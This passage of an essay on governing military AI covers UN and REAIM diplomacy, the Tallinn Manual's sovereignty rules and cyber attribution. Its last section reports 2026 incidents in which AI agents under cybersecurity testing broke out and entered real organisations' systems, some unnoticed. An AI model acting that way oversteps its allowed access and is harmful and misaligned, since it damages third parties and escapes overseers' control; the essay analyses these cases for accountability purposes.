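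The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI and international security, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* describes the REAIM summits and the American declaration as "incubators" for UN action. The resolution asked for states' views, which were due by 11 April 2025 and would inform a report by the Secretary-General (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025).

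| Text | States in favour | What they accepted | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | General aims | Russia, Israel |
| US declaration, November 2023 | 47 | Specific national measures | China, Russia |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Principles, including human control of nuclear decisions | China, Russia |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 | Applying international law and further discussion | Russia, North Korea |
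| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 | Principles for use and oversight | United States, China |

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. Endorsements of the summit texts came close to that number and then fell, while support for the UN resolution passed it easily, but mostly by committing governments to keep talking. The fall in 2026 is especially hard to reconcile with a theory of cascades. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. About 85 countries attended the summit, in Spain, and fewer than half endorsed the result. The United States, which had started one of these initiatives and supported the others, had stopped endorsing them by 2026.

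At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government also set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). It had set up a similar expert commission for cyberspace, with the same institute in The Hague running the secretariat. GC REAIM's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), offers strategic guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. Sweijs is scientific adviser to the secretariat, so his and Romansky's assessment is partly an insider's.

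The UN held its first exchanges on military AI as a whole in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were informal and open to every member state. Earlier UN talks had concentrated on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) explains that the new exchanges were meant to complement those talks by covering the whole life of a system and all its military uses, including software that only advises a human commander. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, see a chance to merge the scattered initiatives into one permanent forum, much as the cyber talks ended in the Global Mechanism. They expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

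### Translating the cyber norms

UNIDIR made the comparison with cyberspace explicit in September 2026, when it published *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study of how to translate the norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace to military AI. The study draws lessons for future talks from the security of information and communications technologies, and highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. It shows that the borrowing is deliberate, whereas the summits and declarations alone would show only a resemblance to the cyber campaigns.

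It follows other work linking the two fields. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), also of UNIDIR, list voluntary norms of responsible behaviour and confidence-building measures among the existing tools that states could apply to military AI. Persi Paoli also contributed to the Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025), whose subtitle calls cyber policy a "governance blueprint".

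UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opened a project that began by mapping the risks, on the grounds that traditional ways of preventing and managing incidents might not be adequate for AI. Puscas (2024), in a paper also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, continued the project from a multilateral perspective. Her acknowledgements list the Netherlands, South Korea and Microsoft among the funders of the institute's AI work. The promoters of the earlier campaigns were therefore also paying for research on the next set of norms. This helps explain why the ideas spread, though it doesn't discredit the research.

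A directory of contacts is probably the easiest part of the cyber framework to reuse. If a drone's navigation software fails and the drone crosses a border, its owner needs to reach someone on the other side within minutes to say that it was an accident. The two governments can do this without agreeing on how to build drones, or even on what "responsible AI" means, as long as someone answers the call.

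### Rules about targets and rules about design

Most cyber norms that restrain states concern targets and conduct, such as the norms against disabling a power grid or attacking a computer emergency response team. The American declaration and similar texts mainly cover how armed forces design, test and supervise their own systems. Comparing the two shows where cyber norms would be straightforward to adapt to military AI.

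| UN cyber norm | Possible military AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Consider all the evidence before blaming a state | Consider malfunction before treating an incident as an attack | Well |
| Secure supply chains against hidden functions | Check data, models and components before use | Fairly well |
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | Keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons | As a clear prohibition, but a breach would be harder to see |
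| Do not let others use your territory for wrongful acts | Keep military AI from armed groups | Poorly, because software is easy to copy |
| No counterpart | Train operators and preserve human judgement | Needs a new norm |

The last row contains much of what people care about in military AI, and compliance is harder to observe there than in cyberspace. If hackers cut off a city's electricity, everyone knows that something has happened, even if they argue about who did it. But if an army bombs the wrong building, outsiders can't tell from the ruins whether an officer spent ten minutes checking the computer's recommendation or approved it in seconds.

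An army can also keep a human in the process while removing most of the judgement. Ten officers working ten-hour shifts have 6,000 minutes between them. They can spend ten minutes on each target if the software recommends 600 a day, but only one minute if it recommends 6,000. A human approves every strike in both cases, so the government can truthfully say it kept its promise.

Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023) made a related criticism after the first REAIM summit. Participants agreed that responsible use was important, for instance by retaining human control over force, but not on what that meant, and the phrase allowed them to stay vague. This vagueness might even weaken efforts to agree on binding rules. It is partly justified, because the right amount of checking differs between a missile defence system with seconds to respond and a planned raid. *Operationalising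 responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) finds a gap between high-level principles and the norms that govern actual operations, which depend heavily on context. Requiring the same number of minutes for checking every system would be a bad rule, but a government could still publish how it decides the number for each kind of system.

Sweijs and Romansky think norms spread best when key states can accept them, others can verify compliance and someone can enforce it. The current AI principles do reasonably well on acceptance but badly on verification and enforcement. Sweijs and Romansky suggest that secrecy need not rule out verification, which could combine technical checks with confidence-building, and they want future norms to go into technical and operational detail. More detail would make compliance easier to check, but some states would probably decline to sign.

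Armed forces have their own reasons to follow many of the design norms for military AI, even without outside monitoring. Testing, for example, helps them get weapons that work. This is an advantage over the cyber norm against hacking power grids, which requires states to give up an option. Armed forces have less incentive to follow norms on human judgement, because checking takes time and an army may fear that its enemy will skip it.

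Practice may set norms for military AI before diplomats do. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) treats human control as the leading case of an emerging norm. In earlier research on air defence, Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had reduced what operators did, and that this had quietly lowered the standard for acceptable control. On that view, engineers and officers make norms as they build and use systems, regardless of what their governments have signed.

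UNIDIR has accordingly started to address companies. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that make military AI at the third REAIM summit. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that companies make the design choices that shape these systems long before anyone deploys them. With the Digital Geneva Convention, by contrast, a company asked states to restrain themselves. A defence ministry can also write the guidelines into its contracts and refuse to pay a supplier that ignores them, which gives it leverage that cyber diplomats never had over a rival's hackers.

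## Expert manuals of law: from the Tallinn Manual to a manual on AI in warfare

UN negotiators agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, but left open what it requires in particular cases. The same year, a group of lawyers published the *Tallinn Manual*, which gave a far more detailed answer. The manual has no legal force, but government lawyers often consult it when deciding whether a cyber operation is lawful. Michael Schmitt, who directed it, now leads work on a similar manual on AI in warfare at the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point.

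### How the experts wrote the manual

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn, Estonia, in 2008. Ingber (2017), in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, identifies the 2007 attacks on Estonia as the event that prompted the manual. The centre invited Schmitt to assemble a group of about twenty experts, who began work in 2009. They took part in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments.

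The 2013 edition covered the most severe cyber operations, which amount to a use of force or take place during armed conflict. States rarely face such operations. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, the 2017 edition added the law on incidents that states deal with day to day. Its 154 rules cover subjects ranging from human rights to satellites and embassies.

All the experts had to agree on the text of each rule. Jensen (2018), who belonged to both groups of experts, describes the method in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Each rule is short and printed in bold, and the commentary below it gives examples and records disagreements. The wording of the commentary indicates how many experts held each view. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, "a few" means one or two, and "acknowledged a view" means that none of the experts held it.

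Before the experts finished the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, the Dutch government held meetings where more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, commented on the drafts. The experts were free to ignore the comments, but Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals* that in many cases the project's leaders adjusted the text to accommodate them.

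This kind of manual is older than cyber law. Schmitt mentions one on the laws of war that scholars published in 1880, which heavily influenced the treaty regulations of 1899 and 1907. The statute of the International Court of Justice also allows judges to use the work of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. Cyber lawyers borrowed the method from the law of war, so AI lawyers who copy the Tallinn method are bringing it back to that field.

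In 2021 CCDCOE launched a five-year project to write a third edition, again under Schmitt, and invited experts anywhere to suggest changes online. It undertook the revision mainly because states had begun to publish their own views of the law. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its scholars had contributed text on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which suggests that drafting was still under way. In November 2026 CCDCOE's home page listed a new paper on a common legal baseline for NATO allies among its recent publications, but no third edition.

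### One intrusion under three views of sovereignty

Rule 4 forbids states to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory and the computers there. The easiest case to judge is an agent who travels to another country and plugs in an infected USB drive; remote intrusions are harder. The experts agreed that remote intrusions can break the rule if they damage equipment or interfere with a government function such as running elections, and sometimes if they only stop equipment from working. They could not agree on whether milder operations break the rule, and most thought that remote spying was not a violation in itself.

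In May 2018 Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, rejected the rule. He accepted sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but he did not think a violation of sovereignty was enough to make an operation unlawful. To count as intervention, an operation has to coerce a state over something that state is entitled to decide for itself. The African Union took nearly the opposite position in 2024, when it declared that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however slight the effects.

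Suppose hackers employed by State A, working from its capital, break into the network of a private brewery in State B. They permanently disable 400 computers, and the brewery stops production for a week. Nobody is hurt, and State A makes no demands.

In the experts' view, State A has broken Rule 4. State B can demand that State A stop and pay for the damage. If State B can show who was responsible, it can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling the server that the hackers used. They must be proportionate and aimed at making State A comply with the law.

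In Britain's view, State A has probably broken no rule of international law. The damage is too small to be a use of force, and State A has not coerced the government of State B. State B could expel diplomats or impose a travel ban, since states may do these things even when no rule has been broken, but it could not justify breaking into State A's server as a countermeasure. On either view, State B could prosecute the hackers under its own criminal law if it caught them.

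The positions differ most over operations of middling severity.

| What State A does remotely | Tallinn experts | Britain | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the brewery's files | No breach, according to most | No breach | Breach |
| Permanently disables 400 computers | Breach | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Deletes State B's voter register just before an election | Breach | Breach of the ban on intervention | Breach |

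The first row would change if State A sent an agent to copy the files in person, because most of the experts thought that spying through a computer while on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty. The brewery loses the same files in both cases. This awkward result comes from applying a rule about territory to networks that cross borders.

Jensen had joined the consensus on Rule 4, but in his article he argues for treating sovereignty differently, as a principle whose effect depends on the domain. States apply it differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and he thinks they can adjust it for cyberspace too.

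The British view gives a country's agencies more freedom to disrupt hostile servers abroad, but it gives foreign agencies the same freedom in that country's networks. A state with strong offensive capabilities might accept that exchange, but other states have little to gain from it, which may be one reason few governments have followed Britain. Schmitt calls the rejection of a sovereignty rule an outlier today. He is not a neutral judge of his own manual's success, but France, Germany and the Netherlands, all NATO allies of Britain, had publicly accepted such a rule by 2021.

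### What governments did with the rules

The best-known test of the manual's influence, *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018), examined how states responded to eleven real cyber operations that took place after the first edition appeared. It found uneven interest among states in making the law more certain, and it was unclear whether they were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. Governments often treated international law as optional and responded partly outside it. Efrony and Shany also thought a growing need to respond to attacks together might make states more favourable to the rules.

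A government's silence about the law after an attack doesn't show that it rejects a rule. It may want to protect its intelligence sources, or to stay free to conduct operations of its own. The study also came out only a year after the second edition, before states had published most of the legal positions now available.

*Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's reply to the study, raises a difficulty with the question itself. The experts claimed to describe the law as it stood at the time, which was June 2016 for the second edition. If they were right, the rules already bound states, whether or not anyone accepted the manual. If the rules needed acceptance, at least some of them were proposals.

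Published national positions are more direct evidence of what governments think the law is. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released theirs shortly before the UN working group's last session in July 2025, and CADE reports that all three discussed sovereignty and the use of force in detail. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published a position by October 2026. That is less than a fifth of the UN's members, although the African Union and the EU have also adopted joint positions. Customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires, so many questions remain open while most states have not published a position of their own.

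Russia and other supporters of a treaty doubt that interpreting existing law will be enough. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report in *International law* that, in the UN talks between 2021 and 2025, Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two approaches, since discussing existing law could lead to negotiations on new rules. An expert manual can help with that discussion by showing what existing law doesn't cover, but it can't replace the negotiations.

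Schmitt's evidence of the manual's influence is mainly that governments cite it, as in the French and Danish military manuals, Dutch policy statements and an Australian strategy. He credits good timing, because almost nobody had done serious work on the subject when the experts started. The Netherlands also paid for week-long courses on cyber law for officials around the world. Another of his explanations is that the commentary included every reasonable view on unsettled points, so governments could usually find support there for what they already thought. This partly undercuts his evidence, because a citation may show only that a government found the manual useful.

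The debate over what counts as an "attack" in wartime is better evidence. Many of the rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks, which the law defines as acts of violence. Suppose malware shuts down a railway's scheduling computers, and engineers restore them by reinstalling the software. Most of the Tallinn experts would not have called this an attack, because nobody had to replace a physical part. A minority thought disabling the system was enough.

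In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja reports that states still divide along similar lines and that some now go further and protect data itself. A recent Ukrainian paper explains its position by comparing it with the Tallinn experts' views. The experts supplied the options from which governments choose, though they did not settle the question.

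### Criticism of the authors

In *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law on Cyber*, Tanodomdej (2019) argues that the experts presented the views of a few Western states as the law of the whole world. Seven of the 19 members of the first group were American, and none came from Russia, China or Iran. The group relied heavily on the military manuals of Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. The second group included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus, but most still came from Western countries. Schmitt chose the members at his own discretion, and Tanodomdej found no published explanation of how he chose them.

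Her strongest example concerns the use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. The experts compared the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional one and offered eight factors to help states judge how others would see it, including how severe the harm is, how quickly it follows and whether the operation has a military character. The list came from a 1999 article by Schmitt, and Tanodomdej found no hard evidence of state practice behind it in either work.

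One factor is how far an operation intrudes into a protected system. Attackers who flood a website with traffic don't enter it, so this factor counts against treating such an operation as force, however much disruption it causes. Much of the 2007 attack on Estonia consisted of such flooding.

The experts could answer that the eight factors are a guide to how governments are likely to react, not a legal test. That weakens the charge that they invented law, but predicting how governments will react also requires evidence from governments. Including experts of more nationalities would not have solved this problem, because there was little state practice to describe.

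Ingber accepts that the authors meant to restate the law, but she thinks they could hardly avoid changing it. States had an incentive to comment on the drafts because the law might develop in ways they didn't want if they left the subject to scholars. Schmitt concedes that an expert group may defer to one dominant member or fall into groupthink. A project on the military uses of space split in two after some members, including Schmitt, decided that others were not objective enough.

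### The manual on AI in warfare

At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, Sean Watts, who directs the new manual project with Schmitt, described it as inspired by the Tallinn manuals, according to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, a report from the National University of Singapore. Klaudia Klonowska is the project's managing director. The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and has since expanded to other military uses of AI, including software that advises commanders. The manual is intended for commanders and their legal advisers.

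The method also resembles that of the Tallinn Manual. The authors intend to explain existing law without creating any, and to include a broad range of reasonable legal views. Technical and legal specialists contribute to the drafts, which editors then review and a "red team" checks for weaknesses. At the time of the Singapore workshop, consultations with states were still to come.

Drafting of the manual began on 15 January 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* lists many workshops since then, on subjects such as naval warfare, cyber operations and state responsibility. A workshop in Texas in May 2025 was for AI companies. Klonowska presented some emerging findings at the CCDCOE's annual conference in Tallinn in May 2026. The institute expects the work to continue into 2027, and the Singapore report gives 2028 as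 the publication date.

The partners include the US Naval War College, the US Air Force Academy, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the universities of Oxford, Reading and Singapore. The group is again mostly Western, with American military institutions at its centre, so critics could repeat much of Tanodomdej's criticism. The Singapore workshop partly remedied this. Speakers from Southeast Asia asked the authors to take account of their states' practice, and an Indonesian colonel, Bagus Jatmiko, warned that systems trained on foreign data might misidentify ships and civilians in the region's crowded waters. Zhixiong Huang, the Chinese member of the second Tallinn group, told the workshop that existing law was insufficient and that military AI needed a new treaty.

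The new manual will also enter a busier field than the first one did. By the time it appears, governments will have made several declarations on military AI and held at least one round of informal UN exchanges. If timing mattered as much to Tallinn's success as Schmitt believes, it may be harder for his second project to become the standard reference.

The legal problem is also different. The Tallinn experts mostly asked whether the effects of a cyber operation, such as a halted railway, resembled those of a conventional operation. When an army uses AI to choose a target, it may drop an ordinary bomb with ordinary effects. The difficult questions are how the commander reached the decision and who is responsible for a mistake. Comparing effects cannot answer these questions, so a manual on AI in warfare will have to do more than apply the Tallinn approach to a new technology.

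### Why the form fits war better than AI development

Experts can restate the law of war at length because there is so much of it. Treaties already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before an attack. A lawyer can therefore ask what precautions a commander must take when software recommends the target. Armed forces also employ legal advisers to answer such questions, and a commander can order soldiers to follow the advice.

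Far less international law governs how a company builds an AI model. No worldwide treaty specifies which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, or when it must stop training. Experts who tried to restate the law on these points would either produce a very short manual or present new rules as existing law.

The Tallinn Manual itself gives less guidance where the law is less specific. Ingber counted nearly 250 pages on the law of armed conflict but only about 30 on human rights, in a book of more than 600. The wartime rules are precise enough to cover the computers of medical units, while the main rule on individual rights provides little more than that people have the same rights online as elsewhere. Ingber thought human rights law might really be less detailed in this area, but also that a project that began with cyber warfare would naturally develop the law of war furthest. Both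 explanations would also apply if a group of military lawyers turned to commercial AI development.

A few parts of the law of war apply to decisions made in peacetime. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face once a war begins. Jonathan Kwik, one of the new manual's drafters, told the Singapore workshop that lawyers have to examine how developers design, train and test a system, as well as how soldiers use it.

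Another speaker, Samuel White, raised the case of an enemy who corrupts a military system's training data in peacetime, so that it later misidentifies targets. He thought the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force gave only partial guidance. The unresolved dispute over Rule 4 makes the law even less clear. Altering the data does not immediately stop anything from working, so even lawyers who accept a sovereignty rule may disagree about whether the enemy has broken it.

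Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the law's clearest constraint on development. It requires states that have joined the protocol to check, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful. If a defence ministry builds its own targeting system, its lawyers can examine the training data from the start. If the ministry adapts a general-purpose model from a private company, the company may have finished training it before the review begins. Article 36 places no duty on the company, which could release the same model to millions of civilians without any such review.

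## Attribution: finding out who did it, proving it and saying so

The brewery's government can take countermeasures only if it can show that State A was behind the break-in. For years, many specialists doubted that anyone could establish who was behind an online attack. Most no longer do, but AI has brought the problem back in a new form. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, and some of the victims didn't notice.

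### From an unsolvable problem to a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan, both then at King's College London, argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that attribution is "what states make of it", because the result depends on how much time, skill and political capital a government devotes to it. They described three assumptions that dominated the debate: that the internet's design made attribution so hard that only a redesign could fix it, that any given case was either solved or unsolved, and that the meaning of the evidence would be obvious once investigators had found it. They thought these views were more limited than wrong.

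"Attributing Cyber Attacks", by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, divides attribution into three levels. Technical investigators ask how the intruders got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine these findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of group could have run it. Officials at the strategic level ask who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Confidence usually falls at the higher levels, because a log file can establish how an intruder got in but rarely reveals a motive.

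In 1998, investigators examined an operation they called Moonlight Maze, in which spies had entered the networks of the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They began with forensic data, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

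Some clues are much better evidence than others. The Chinese military hackers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 set their servers to go inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Investigators often use such patterns, but the patterns are easy to fake. Rare code is better evidence. Researchers were fairly sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a later spying program, because the two programs shared modules that hardly anyone else could have obtained.

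Rid and Buchanan also say that adversaries "reliably make mistakes". Their evidence comes almost entirely from published company reports on detected operations, so it can't show how often careful attackers make none.

### The machine, the people and the state

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes three answers to "Who did it?": the machine that the activity came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on the decision. A network administrator who wants to block an attack may need to identify only the machine, whereas a prosecutor needs to identify a person and a foreign ministry needs to identify a state.

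*Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, applies this scheme to the best-known private attribution. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant accused a group it called APT1 of stealing data from 141 organisations. Mandiant listed the addresses of the group's servers, linked the alias "ugly gorilla" to a man named Wang Dong, and blamed a unit of the Chinese army. A Chinese defence spokesman answered that internet addresses can be stolen. That is a fair objection to the first step, but it doesn't address the evidence about people.

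The last step is partly a legal question. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as an army unit, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Jason Healey, an American cyber policy scholar, has described a spectrum in which states employ, hire, encourage or merely tolerate hackers. Investigators might identify every member of a ransomware gang and still not know where the gang falls on that spectrum. UN experts wrote in their 2015 report that the launch of an attack from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

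### How much a clue is worth

Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that State A carried out an intrusion. They then find a tool that appears in 80% of State A's operations and in 10% of everyone else's. In 100 intrusions like this one, State A would be behind 30 and would use the tool in 24 of them. Others would be behind 70 and would use it in 7. The tool would therefore appear in 31 intrusions, 24 of them State A's, so finding it raises the chance that State A was responsible from 30% to about 77%.

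Suppose instead that State A's rivals have copied the tool and use it in 40% of their operations. They now account for 28 cases with the tool instead of 7, so State A is behind 24 out of 52, or about 46%. The investigators have found the same file, but somebody else is now slightly more likely than State A to have left it there.

Copying like this does happen. Grindal and colleagues give the example of EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed and that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used.

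A second clue can make up some of the loss. If the intruders worked hours that match 70% of State A's operations and 20% of the others', the probability that State A was responsible rises from 46% to 75%. But this calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and a rival that copied the tool to frame State A would probably copy its working hours too.

Rid and Buchanan would distrust this arithmetic. They argue that no routine can calculate attribution, and that formal models may hide a lack of insight behind false precision. Investigators also seldom know what share of a rival's operations use a given tool. The arithmetic still shows which facts matter, above all how many other people have the same tool.

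### Saying so in public

A government that knows who attacked it may prefer to keep quiet. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken tens of millions of records from its Office of Personnel Management. Almost everyone suspected China, but two years later the American government still had not formally accused it. A remark by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, helps explain why. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* quotes him as saying that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

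A government that accuses another state also comes under pressure to respond, for example with sanctions. Companies don't face that pressure, and they gain publicity from naming a state. They are also often quicker. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and the American government did so that October. Governments often withhold their evidence to protect their sources. Eichensehr thinks companies' detailed reports may lead the public to expect more proof than governments want to give.

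Grindal and colleagues counted who made accusations in 82 suspected state-sponsored incidents between 2016 and early 2018. Private actors, including news organisations, did so alone in 48 cases, governments alone in 15, and both in 7. Nobody did in the remaining 12. The attribution rate was therefore 85%, but the incidents came from a list of state-sponsored operations, which would have left out any case in which nobody suspected a state.

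There is less evidence on whether exposure changes what attackers do. Rid and Buchanan collected several reactions:

- The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of a report by the security firm Kaspersky.
- APT1's activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after it.
- The group behind NetTraveler moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.
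- Two other operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, disappeared although Kaspersky had not named even a suspected country.

The last case suggests that much of the disruption came from publishing technical details, since nobody had shamed a government. Exposure makes servers and tools less useful because defenders can block them. But an operation that vanishes may have moved somewhere better hidden, and these cases include no comparison with similar operations that nobody exposed. They show that publicity can disrupt an operation for a while. Whether it deters states is still disputed, and Eichensehr cites the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's argument that naming and shaming does not deter them.

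By 2021 scholars had turned to asking when a government should say publicly who was behind a cyber attack. Egloff and Smeets addressed this in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, on the grounds that states had got better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity had already been attributed.

### The independent body that nobody built

If governments accuse selectively and hide their evidence, an independent investigator might be more convincing. Grindal, Milton Mueller and colleagues compared four proposals for creating one.

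| Proposal | Who would run it | Cases | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Attacks serious enough to count as armed conflict | Attribute, settle disputes and support enforcement |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, academia and civil society | Attacks by states | Investigate and share information |
| RAND, 2017 | Companies, academics and policy experts, without states | Major attacks that a victim refers | Publish findings, with no enforcement |
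| Russian think tank, 2018 | States | Conflicts between governments | Act as a court or arbitrator |

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of RAND's version of an attribution body. Microsoft paid for the study, but the study rejected Microsoft's idea of including governments. It argued that states would refuse to share evidence, bend findings to suit their interests and steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations.

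The proposed consortium would have 20 to 40 expert representatives. A victim would ask for an investigation, and a minority of members could vote to take the case, much as on the US Supreme Court. A small team would examine the evidence while other members looked for flaws in its conclusions. The parties concerned could respond before publication. The final report would give a level of confidence and include any dissent.

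Davis and colleagues admit that some cases would need government intelligence, and that the consortium could then say so and stop. This concession is larger than it looks, because if Rid and Buchanan are right about the most sophisticated operations, the consortium would do best on cases that private firms can already solve.

Grindal and colleagues expected any such body to face three obstacles. Rival states would bring their disputes into it. It would need money to build its own expertise, and governments have little reason to fund an organisation that might expose their spying. Security firms sell this kind of analysis and would presumably want to be paid for it. Mueller's group didn't settle on a design of its own and called for more research first, including on whether a looser network might be enough.

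Eichensehr doubted that centralisation was urgent, because different accusers persuade different audiences and companies have a commercial reason to check each other's work. In 2019 a group of academics was planning something more modest, a form of peer review for attributions, according to *Scholars lead push on developing independent, transnational centers to 'vet' cyber-attack attributions* (Baksh, 2019). These were forecasts and arguments from the time, so they don't prove why the larger proposals failed. But those proposals faced real obstacles, and the existing system gave firms and governments enough of what they wanted that few had reason to pay for a new one.

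### Tying an act to an AI system

When an AI agent causes damage, an investigator has to find out which system acted, who developed it and who set it to work. These questions resemble Lin's division into machine, person and responsible party, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that anyone borrowed from Lin. Agents add a new complication because, unlike a hacker's computer, they may do something that neither their developer nor their user wanted.

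Identifiers for agents would help with the first link. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, so that investigators would know whom to look into and anyone affected would know whom to ask to shut it down. If an agent flooded a small hotel with false bookings, the hotel could report the identifier to the company that runs the agent. The company could then match the identifier to a customer's account without telling the hotel who the customer is.

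Chan and colleagues compared these identifiers to those of individual aircraft. Chan and others later compared infrastructure for agents to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Part of this research is therefore explicitly modeled on internet engineering, but its link to research on state hackers is weaker.

Identifiers work best on people who don't want to hide. Someone planning a crime could run an openly available model without an identifier. Recognising the model would then reveal little about the culprit, just as the copied tool revealed little about State A. Websites could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but this would disadvantage users with good reasons for anonymity.

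International agreements on AI would need attribution too. A government that accused another of secretly training a forbidden model would have to identify the data centre, the organisation using it and the state's part in the decision. Monitoring might identify the data centre, but the accuser would still have to decide how much intelligence to reveal. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that agreement on cyber norms has not been enough by itself. Cyber diplomacy has a documented influence on this question in military AI, where UNIDIR's 2026 study on translating the cyber norms covers accountability.

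### Who found the intrusions of 2026

The first of the year's cases to become public began like an ordinary attribution problem. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intruder in its systems and concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had been running on its models, which had got out of a test. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that one agent had been inside for about two and a half days before the main attack. Hugging Face also produced the fullest early account, a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI to publish more itself.

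OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. This incident dated from January, and the first search had missed it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

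It is less clear who first noticed the intrusions by Meta's and Google's models. The Meta case apparently came out through journalists. The Information ran an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported the company's confirmation on 5 August. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May (Willison, 2026), and Google confirmed this in September.

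In these cases, the developers had more complete evidence than investigators of state hacking usually do. Their records could include every action the model took and the reasoning it wrote down, so they did not have to reconstruct the intruder's movements from fragments. But no one was reading those records at the time.

Assigning responsibility was harder. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's statement, which blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that Meta used for testing. Anthropic also worked with Irregular and called the error a misunderstanding between the two companies, but said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation.

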